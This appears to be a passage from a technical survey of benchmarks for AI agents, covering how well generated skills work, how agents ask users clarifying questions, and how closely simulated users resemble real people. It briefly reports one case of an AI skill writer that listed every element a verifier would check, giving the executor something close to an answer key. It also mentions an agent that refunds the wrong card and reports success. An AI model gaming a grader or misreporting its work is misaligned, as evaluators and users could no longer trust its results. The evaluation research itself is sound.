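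Zhou and colleagues compared five methods for generating skills. The simplest is a single prompt. SkillNet uses a toolkit for creating skills, Skill Seekers converts repositories and documents into skills, and Anthropic's Skill Creator drafts, evaluates and refines a skill. EvoSkill also learns from trajectories of earlier attempts made without a generated skill. They ran each method with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

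That gives 30 generators, and the same executor, MiniMax-2.5 running in Claude Code, tested the skills from all of them. It had three tries at each task and passed if any of them succeeded (pass@3). It was instructed to use a skill at least once. This largely avoids the unopened skills that Ying and colleagues found, but it also means the benchmark barely tests whether an agent would choose to open a skill based on its description.

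### Results on SkillGenBench

The table gives each method's pass@3, averaged over the six models, and a score for the structure of its skills. The next part explains this score.

| Method | Code tasks solved (%) | Document tasks solved (%) | Structure score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 13.8 | 23.4 | – |
| Single prompt | 12.2 | 21.9 | 49.8 |
| EvoSkill | 10.8 | 23.2 | 50.0 |
| SkillNet | 12.5 | 21.4 | 59.1 |
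| Skill Creator | 12.2 | 22.9 | 54.0 |
| Skill Seekers | 14.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

Skill Seekers did best, but it gained fewer than two tasks out of 187 over using no skill. The other four methods scored lower than no skill on both kinds of task. On code, 16 of the 30 generators made the executor worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses to skills that describe an interface wrongly, leave out steps or make false assumptions, because these errors can override what the executor already knew.

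The model that wrote the skill mattered at least as much as the method. With SkillNet, the agent solved 17.9% of the code tasks when GPT-5 wrote the skills and 5.7% when MiniMax-M2.7 wrote them. Giving the models more room to write helped up to about 64,000 tokens, with little gain beyond that.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the score 2,000 times, each time on 187 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark with repeats allowed. The resulting 95% confidence intervals extend about 5 points either way. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing, for example, the single prompt scored 12.8% (8.0 to 17.6) and Skill Seekers 19.2% (13.9 to 24.6). Halving the intervals would take about four times as many tasks.

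Two methods may differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. Both methods faced the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could detect a smaller difference than comparing two separate intervals. But the intervals reflect only the choice of tasks, not how much a score would change if the same generator wrote its skills again.

Zhou and colleagues compared skills written in advance with skills written for a known task, using GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus on code repositories. The skills written in advance tended to do worse, and in some cases they did worse than having no skill. The shop therefore has reason to be wary of a score from skills written with the task in view.

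### Why well-structured skills can fail

The structure score comes from automatic rules that check the text of a skill, without running it, for things like setup instructions, a description of inputs and outputs, and references to the source material. SkillNet had the highest structure score. Skill Seekers had the lowest but solved the most tasks. The differences in tasks solved are so small that this result alone is weak evidence that structure and success are unrelated.

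The failures suggest there may be a gap, though. On tasks from code repositories, 53% of the wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues classified came from runtime errors or missing dependencies. A rule can check that a skill has a setup section, but not that the commands in it work. On tasks from documents about a specialist subject, 44% of the failures involved a misapplied rule or a wrong state, and 37% involved a wrong number or formula. A refund skill can be well structured and still give the wrong limit, such as 30 days instead of 14.

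*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. A GPT-5.4 judge was shown 151 pairs of skills and asked which skill in each pair would help an agent more. It was right 46.4% of the time, about chance. When the skills' effects differed by 5 points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the skill it preferred was usually the worse one. In one pair that the researchers examined closely, the better skill contained a specific instruction to calculate values beforehand because some spreadsheet programs don't evaluate formulas, while the worse skill gave general advice about planning.

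The judge's accuracy rose to 73.8% when it looked for specific failures, concrete actions and warnings about risky steps. That figure is probably too high, because Huang and colleagues had derived these criteria from pairs in the same experiment. Adding the criteria to the generator's instructions was a better test, and it improved the skills in all nine settings tried, by 1.55 points on average.

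### Skills that agents write for themselves

SkillsBench compares agents with no skill, with curated skills and with skills they have written themselves. The figures differ between versions of the paper. In the February 2026 version, self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points across five pairings of model and harness. The later, 87-task version reports much larger losses on three pairings:

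| Model and harness | No skill (%) | Self-generated (%) | Curated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The experiment changed along with the models, so the larger losses don't show that newer models write worse skills. In February, the agent wrote down useful procedures and then went on to the task. In the later version, one session wrote the skills and a fresh session attempted the task with them.

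They also do not show that the skills themselves caused the whole loss. Li and colleagues examined a small number of attempts with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 attempts from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never read or mentioned the generated skill, so its contents could not have affected the outcome. In Claude Code, writing the skill and doing the task shared one environment, and on one task the writing used up the attempt before the agent produced an answer. The best result was flawed for a different reason: the writer had worked inside the graded environment and listed every page element the verifier would check, which gave the executor something close to an answer key.

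In the notation above, g and e change together from one row of the table to the next, because each model writes the skills that it later uses. SkillGenBench avoids this by giving all the skills to one executor and telling it to use them. Its results also suggest that skills written by models often don't help, but this depends on the material the models write them from. Huang and colleagues had five models write skills from records of agents' earlier attempts at similar tasks, and tested the skills on six executors in five domains. Performance improved in 75% of the combinations and fell in most of the rest.

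### When the best generator depends on the executor

Testing with one executor can pick the wrong generator. Take two invented generators, A and B, and two executors, X and Y:

| | Executor X | Executor Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Generator B | 50% | 45% | 47.5% |

A benchmark that uses only executor X would put generator A 10 points ahead of generator B. With executor Y, B is ahead by 15 points, and B also has the better average. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the generator depends on the executor. A might write short skills with gaps that X can fill in, while B spells out steps that Y needs but that distract X.

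The right choice depends on which executor will do the work. If X handles a share q of the tasks and Y handles the rest, A succeeds on 30 + 30q percent of them and B on 45 + 5q percent, so A is better only when q is above 0.6. A company that runs everything on X should choose A, and the benchmark would have led it to the right choice. A company that publishes skills for many agents should be more careful about relying on the benchmark.

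*EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) found such a reversal among models that write and edit a library of skills as tasks come in, each trained with a different executor. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the skill writer trained with Qwen3-8B scored 50.0% when Qwen3-8B did the chores, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 41.1%. When GPT-OSS-120B did the chores, the first writer scored 59.6% and the second 69.6%. Training had fitted each writer to one executor, so a reversal was more likely here than among the general-purpose generators in SkillGenBench.

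*Work2Skill* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each write skills for 64 computer tasks, then had each model attempt the tasks with both sets. GPT-5.5's skills did better with both executors. Their lead was larger when GPT-5.5 was the executor, at 9.4 percentage points, or six tasks.

Studies agree more that the same skill can help one executor much more than another. In *SkillRevise* (2026), skills written by GPT-5.5 raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on 57 tasks from 28.1% to 57.9%, but raised Kimi 2.6's only from 28.1% to 33.3%. Huang and colleagues gave one spreadsheet skill to six executors, and the gains ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. These differences don't by themselves change which generator is best, but they make the gain measured on one executor a poor estimate of the gain on another.

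Developers can't avoid this by having their strongest agent write the skills. GPT-5.4 scored highest without a skill on Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks, but of the five models that wrote skills, its skills helped least on average. The much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most helpful ones. *SkillGen* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, where the small model Qwen-2.5-7B was the best skill writer on average.

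SkillGenBench uses only one executor, so its results can't show whether its ranking of methods would hold with other executors. One likely reason for this choice is the number of attempts required. Testing 30 generators on 187 tasks, with three attempts per task, takes 16,830 attempts, and each additional executor could add the same number.

### Measuring badly and measuring only a part

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that SkillGenBench under-represents parts of deployment, but this limitation does not imply that the benchmark measures skill writing badly.

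Some evidence suggests that this setup measures skill writing badly. The sample is too small to distinguish between most of the methods, the only executor may favour some of them, and a model judges some of the outputs. EvoSkill also had to run without its usual repeated rounds of improvement, so its score may understate the full method's ability. More tasks, more executors and a fuller version of EvoSkill would reduce these problems.

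None of those changes would make the test cover more of deployment. In SkillGenBench, a complete written instruction replaces the user, a sealed container replaces the outside world, and each skill stays as the generator wrote it. Suppose two refund skills are identical except that one tells the agent to check the payment record before retrying a payment that timed out. In a container where payments never time out, both skills earn the same score, and adding more tasks there would not separate them. The scores would be correct for the conditions tested, but they would not show which skill could pay a customer twice.

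## Working with a user: incomplete requests, clarification and correction

The customer with two kettles gave no order number, asked for an exception and changed her mind twice. A benchmark that gives the agent one complete written request leaves all of this out, even if the task takes fifty steps.

### Two kinds of interaction

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding benchmarks using the distinction between interaction with an environment and interaction with a user. An agent fixing a bug interacts with its environment when it runs a command, reads the error and tries something else, and the aim of the work stays the same throughout. A user may know things that no file contains, and can also reject the result or ask for something different. In SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, an agent may take many steps with files and tests, but the request never changes, so a long trajectory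 doesn't show that a benchmark tests work with a user.

Clarification means getting missing information, such as which kettle broke, from a user whose goal the agent shares. A customer who asks a shop for an exception to its rules is negotiating, because the customer and the shop may want different things.

### What users of coding agents do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user prompts. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of version-control work (12.6%), new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). A benchmark that grades only code changes cannot score how well an agent helps a user understand existing code.

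In the sessions with Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. Users pushed back on about 46% of its responses by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. Together, interruptions and pushback affected 50.2% of prompts.

More questions from the agent would have prevented only some of this pushback, because questions about the user's wishes don't prevent ordinary bugs, and some users learn what they want only when they see a first attempt. A session with pushback can still succeed. A model judge gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

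The 46% is an estimate, because a language model labelled the pushback, and it applies to one group of early adopters. The developers worked on public projects and had chosen to install a tool that logs their sessions. About 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own code repository. Sessions in which a user abandoned the agent's work entirely may be missing from the data.

Baumann and colleagues also sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" keep a stable goal and make precise corrections, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" switch goals partway through. Nitpickers were the most common of the three.

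### How τ-bench and τ²-Bench add a user

A task in τ-bench runs as follows:

1. A language model playing the customer receives private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent can't see these.
2. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its database.
3. The two exchange messages. The agent has to draw out the details, check them against the policy and make any permitted changes.
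4. When the conversation ends, a program checks the database and the agent's answers.

The simulated customer in Yao and colleagues' design can only talk. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telephone company whose customers can also act. If a customer has no mobile data, the cause may be a roaming setting in the company's records, which the agent can change, or airplane mode on the phone, which only the customer can turn off. The customer has 30 tools for reading and changing the state of a simulated phone. The agent must work out what the customer should check, explain it and interpret the reply.

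Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it, one or more tool calls that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. Combining the faults gave 2,285 possible tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. An agent passes a task if the final state satisfies every check, such as that the phone is connected again.

They also ran a version without a customer, in which the agent controlled the phone's tools itself. Pass rates were about 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a customer. In the earlier notation, this experiment changes u but not the kind of problem. The best of three named results was 49%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the gap may be different now.

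The final state doesn't show how many questions the agent asked or whether it needed them. Other researchers have tested this by removing information from tasks.

### Removing information from a request

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, TheAgentCompany and MCP-Atlas. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm. In MCP-Atlas, agents call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so.

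A model divided each request into pieces of four kinds:

- **Goal:** what the agent should produce.
- **Constraint:** the rules and thresholds, such as what counts as a "top" customer.
- **Input:** which file or data source to use.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as who "the team" is.

Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of information from each request and ran agents several times on the incomplete versions. Agents failed every attempt on 121 of the 285 resulting variants and had both successes and failures on 94. In the other 70, they reliably inferred what was missing, so a question would have wasted the user's time. A simulated user had the deleted information and answered only questions about it.

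The table shows pass@3 on the 100 MCP-Atlas variants:

| Model | Complete request (%) | Incomplete, no questions (%) | Incomplete, questions allowed (%) | Attempts with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

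Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three of the models had solved, so those three score 100% on the complete requests. Missing information is therefore the likely cause of the drop on incomplete requests. Asking clarifying questions recovered more than half of the loss for three of the five models, but none returned to its original score.

Results varied more on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On TheAgentCompany, where agents often fail even with complete requests, asking added only 4 to 7 points.

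### Missing goals and missing rules

Agents often fail to finish a task when the request leaves out the goal, but a missing rule may go unnoticed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by scoring task completion and rule compliance separately. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete form and six incomplete forms, in which the goal, context or constraints are either vague or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every form three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

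| Request | Finished (%) | Kept the rules (%) | Both (%) | Estimated gain if someone had answered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before but almost always broke a rule. Similarly, a refund agent that wasn't given the 30-day limit would pay a late claim and report success. The agents' results suggest that a shop should write its rules into the skill and not expect the agent to ask about them. They don't show that agents disobey rules, because nobody had told these agents the rules.

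The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked a question, Huang, Li and colleagues substituted the same agent's average result on the complete task. This assumes that the reply would have supplied all the missing information, so the real gains could be smaller.

The harness also affected how often agents asked. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses.

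### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent could raise its pass rate by asking about everything, but few users would put up with it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents for asking unnecessary questions as well as for failing to ask necessary ones. Its 300 tasks, half coding and half database queries, contain 1,131 "blockers", which are gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that the agent can't resolve alone. Each task has three to five, and the agent must resolve them all to pass. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", with no time limit given to define "quick".

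They score the questions with three quantities:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions
- recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions were relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

These are the results on the database tasks, with success measured by pass@3:

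| Model | Success, complete request (%) | Success, blockers and questions (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

The two GPT models asked too few questions. Gemini found most of the blockers but also asked many irrelevant questions. No model passed more than 9.4% of the coding tasks when it had to ask for information.

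The pass rates understate how well the agents asked questions, because one unresolved blocker fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Recall is a better measure of how often the agents noticed a gap.

Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model's questions and pass rate both improved, and the gains transferred between coding and database tasks.

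### When an answer still helps

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of an answer changes during a task. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants, removed the agent's ability to ask questions, and inserted the missing information at a chosen point. They chose that point based on how many actions the same model needed when it had the complete request.

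| Missing information | Never supplied (%) | Supplied at 10% (%) | At 50% (%) | At 90% (%) | Complete from the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal at the start recovered almost all of the lost performance, while those that learned it halfway through recovered very little. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so following one wrong approach can use up much of the attempt.

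Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer, but on SWE-Bench Pro even an answer given 90% of the way through was better than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 pairings of model and task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

When agents were left to decide whether to ask for clarification, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions per model on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

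But an agent can't ask all its questions at the start, because some gaps appear only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues removed the tools for exploring the database, the share of blockers that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible compromise is for the agent to confirm the goal first and ask about data when it finds something missing.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the refund agent guesses that the customer means the newer kettle, and such guesses are right 80% of the time. Refunding the wrong order costs the shop 15 dollars to put right, while a question costs 1 dollar in the customer's time and delay. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 15 = 3 dollars, so the agent should ask. If its guesses were right 95% of the time, the expected cost would be 75 cents and it should go ahead. The agent should ask when:

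- chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

This assumes that the customer's answer settles the matter.

The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice between searching and asking, with separate costs for searching, interrupting the user, answering and waiting. In a simplified version, each search costs 10 cents, and there is a 50% chance that the customer's old messages identify the kettle. If they do, each search has an 80% chance of finding the answer.

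The first search has a 40% chance of success, so it saves an expected 40 cents of the 1-dollar cost of asking the user. After one failure, the chance falls to 13%, which still just makes another 10-cent search worthwhile. After two failures it is 3%, and the agent should ask.

Wang and colleagues find that an agent may do better to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits, because waiting then wastes less time. Their model assumes that the agent knows all these probabilities, but the HiL-Bench results suggest that agents often fail to notice that they are guessing.

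Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent would adjust to the value of a user's time. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help. Across 300 attempts, it asked the busy user 124 questions and the waiting user 266. It completed 39.3% of the intermediate goals when it couldn't ask questions, 56.0% with the busy user and 64.9% with the waiting one. The gain was about 0.13 percentage points per question with the busy user, and about 0.06 for each of the 142 additional questions with the waiting one.

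A question is also wasted if the user can't answer it. Someone reporting a bug can say which web address appears in the error message but probably not what state the program's cache is in. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask useful questions that users could answer. On bug reports with information removed, CLARITI's questions helped a coding agent about as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked an average of 3.0 per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

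### Turning real sessions into tests

In all these experiments, researchers decided what information to omit. Wu and colleagues instead used conversations in which real users had omitted information. They built the 109 tasks of SWE-Together, published in June 2026, from 11,260 recorded coding sessions.

Simple rules first selected sessions that had several user messages, real code changes and an identifiable public project. A model then rejected those whose main result depended on something outside the code, such as a deployment, private credentials or the state of a live service. Another agent rebuilt each remaining session in a sealed environment, with the code as it stood when the user started.

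Fewer than 1% of sessions survived filtering, so the 109 tasks don't represent ordinary use. The filtering excludes both requests to explain code (the most common specific kind of request in SWE-chat), because they change nothing, and work on live services, because nobody can recreate it reliably.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user, because the user's old messages might not fit a new agent's work. For example, "You forgot the error handling" makes no sense if the new agent remembered it. They gave the model an analysis of the original session, including what the user wanted and what had prompted each message. After every agent turn, the simulated user reads a summary of the agent's work and either stays silent or sends one message, which may ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell it to check something outside the conversation. Four annotators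 could not reliably tell the simulated users from the real ones. Unlike a real user, the simulated one can't interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn.

Wu and colleagues set a rubric for each task in advance to score the final code. A model judge inspects the code, runs checks and marks each goal as met or unmet. Goals have different weights, and a run passes if it earns at least 0.85 out of 1. On the 93 tasks where the original user's solution was available, those solutions passed only 78% of the time, partly because some rubrics include steps that a finished patch can't show, such as explaining the change to the user.

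They also count how much the simulated user had to steer the agent. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a milder nudge, such as a sceptical question, as 0.2. Each model attempted every task twice in the same harness, OpenCode:

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Passed both times (%) | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 52 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 48 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 46 | 1.59 |
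| GLM-5.2 | 55 | 42 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52 | 35 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 29 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40 | 26 | 2.17 |

### Whether one-shot scores are enough

Across the seven models, those with higher pass rates tended to need fewer corrections (the correlation was −0.92, where −1 is a perfect negative linear relation). A developer might conclude that a one-shot score, measured on a single complete request, is enough to choose an agent.

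Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.99, and even that is calculated as if the models were independent, although two are Claude models and two are GLM models. The result also depends heavily on the extremes. Leaving out MiniMax-2.7 weakens the correlation to −0.81, and among the four models with pass rates between 52% and 58%, the two weaker ones needed slightly fewer corrections.

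More importantly, the pass rates come from the same conversations as the corrections, after the simulated user had already helped, so they are not one-shot scores. An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to receive corrections and fail, which links the two measures whether or not a one-shot test could have predicted either. Testing the developer's conclusion would require running the same models on the same tasks with complete requests and comparing the results.

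Experiments that test the same models on complete and incomplete requests count against relying on one-shot scores. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, four models scored within 5 points of one another when requests were complete, but their scores ranged from 5.3% to 39.3% when they had to ask for missing information. In AM-Bench, the two GPT models scored highest of the five tested on complete requests but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete ones. Nobody answered the models' questions in AM-Bench, so the order might change with a user who replies.

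Even if the rankings matched perfectly, the shop owner would have no estimate of how often customers will have to correct the agent. A developer choosing between two agents with similar pass rates might reasonably prefer the one that needs less steering.

### The same task with three kinds of user

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) compares one-shot and interactive runs on the same coding tasks. In the interactive runs, a simulated user knows the full task and the reference solution, and reveals the task in stages. It plays an expert nitpicker, a vague requester or a mind changer, the three user types from SWE-chat. A second model checks whether each user message fits the role and the task, and sends it back for rewriting if it doesn't. The agent succeeds if its final code passes the original benchmark's tests.

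Their pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenCode on 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| User | Tasks solved | Tasks where the agent broke a working test |
|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 3 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Expert nitpicker | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Mind changer | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Vague requester | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

One task involved a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. Given the complete request, the agent fixed it by changing one line. With the vague simulated user, it made the same kind of small fix, and the user then asked whether this covered every combination of models. The agent responded with a large rewrite that broke ten tests that had been passing, and the simulated user accepted it.

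With 11 tasks and an older model, a difference of one solved task means little. The increase in broken tests is more suggestive, but it also rests on a few cases. Extra turns give an agent more chances to break working code, while a user who has seen the solution can steer the agent towards the right answer. These effects could cancel out in the number of tasks solved. A useful comparison would therefore need many more tasks and a separate count of broken tests.

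## Simulated users: how well they stand in for people

In the Astropy task, the simulated user accepted a rewrite that broke ten passing tests. A real developer might have run the tests and rejected it. Most of the experiments on questions and corrections used a language model as the user, so their results indicate performance with customers only if the model behaves enough like a person.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

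A simulated user can be faithful in different ways:

- **Role adherence:** it follows its private instructions about what it knows, what it wants and when it may reveal each fact.
- **Realism:** it writes and behaves as real users do, including their vagueness and impatience.
- **Ranking agreement:** the agents that do better with it also do better with real users.

Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents, P and Q, and tries them with real people and with three simulated customers. Each customer has instructions to give the order number only when asked and to refuse store credit. All the figures are invented.

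| Customer | Follows instructions | Behaves like a person | Agent P succeeds (%) | Agent Q succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | – | 70 | 55 |
| Simulated customer A | Yes | No | 90 | 90 |
| Simulated customer B | No | Yes | 50 | 55 |
| Simulated customer C | No | No | 85 | 70 |

Customer A follows every instruction but sends long, orderly messages that few shoppers would write. Agent Q struggles with short, vague messages, but A never sends any, so Q looks as good as the other agent.

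Simulated customer B types "kettle broke, want money back" and shows impatience like a real shopper, but it accepts store credit if the agent offers it. Only agent P offers credit before paying a refund. Real people decline the credit and get their money, but B accepts it, so P fails the task.

Customer C gives its order number in the first message and thanks the agent constantly. This makes the job easier for both agents by the same amount, so tests with C still rank them correctly. The shop would pick the right agent but expect it to succeed 85% of the time, when the real rate is 70%.

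### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. ("Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the gap between a simulation and the real world.) They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks and chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each task. They also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

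The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time, and less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to those four models' difficulty with complicated instructions, since the four did not behave much like people either.

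The simulated customers wrote differently from people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages used polite words, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A person typed only a name and postcode, had to supply a user ID when the lookup failed, and then couldn't say which order it was, in a conversation that took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same name and postcode in full sentences, the agent found the order at once, and the conversation took three turns.

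Simulated and human users also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent pulled up the wrong airline reservation, a person bluntly repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, acting as the user, apologised, asked for help and offered the agent another way forward, which gives an agent few chances to fail.

The 63.6% comes from participants who were paid to act out somebody else's problem. A real customer who has lost 40 dollars on a broken kettle may be more persistent or more careful.

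### When the customer and the verifier disagree

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent and answered whether it had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's verifier had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes.

Customers are probably wrong in some of these disagreements, because they can't see the database. If an agent refunds the wrong card and reports success, the customer may still be satisfied. In other cases both verdicts may be reasonable. The survey let people answer that a policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, and the verifier had passed 81% of the conversations where they chose that answer. Audits by Zhu and colleagues and by Vaghasiya and colleagues also found faults in τ-bench's verifier. A shop that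 wants both correct records and satisfied customers therefore needs to measure both.

A language model's answers to a satisfaction survey can't simply replace people's. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had both people and GPT-5.1 rate the conversations. When asked whether the agent felt human (no, partly or yes), GPT-5.1 answered more than one level higher than people on average. It was also more willing to use the agent again, but slightly less inclined to agree that the task was done.

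### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulated users, Zhou, Sun and colleagues average six scores from 0 to 100 into a User-Sim Index. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and how early, how the user seeks clarification, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. For each rate they count, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulated user's value m with the human value h:

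- similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller of m and h) ÷ (m + h)

Two equal rates score 100. For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3, or about 48.

The fifth score measures how close the agent's success rate with the simulated user is to its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and subtract the average gap from 100. The sixth score measures how closely the simulated user's survey ratings match people's. The table's column for people shows how well separate groups of participants match one another, which is a practical ceiling for the simulated user's scores.

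| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. GPT-4o wrote much less like a person, yet the agent's success rates with it were slightly closer to its success rates with human users. Averaging the components hides this difference, so a developer should look at the component that matters for the decision. The index also leaves out role adherence and ranking agreement. Its score for reactions to errors is rough, because it counts angry words and changes of plan whether or not they follow a mistake by the agent.

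Telling a model to act more like a person can backfire. In a trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was instructed to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found a similar conflict using human conversations from the same study. The agent succeeded in 61% of those conversations. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer from τ²-Bench's ordinary instructions, the agent's success rate differed from that by 9 points. The paper then added personas produced by the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which searches for personas that make a model behave more like real users. With these personas, a model judge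 found it much harder to tell the simulated customer from a person, but the error in the success rate grew to 22 points. A persona can make a simulated customer sound human while also making the task harder or the customer less cooperative than a real one.

### People who differ from the simulated user

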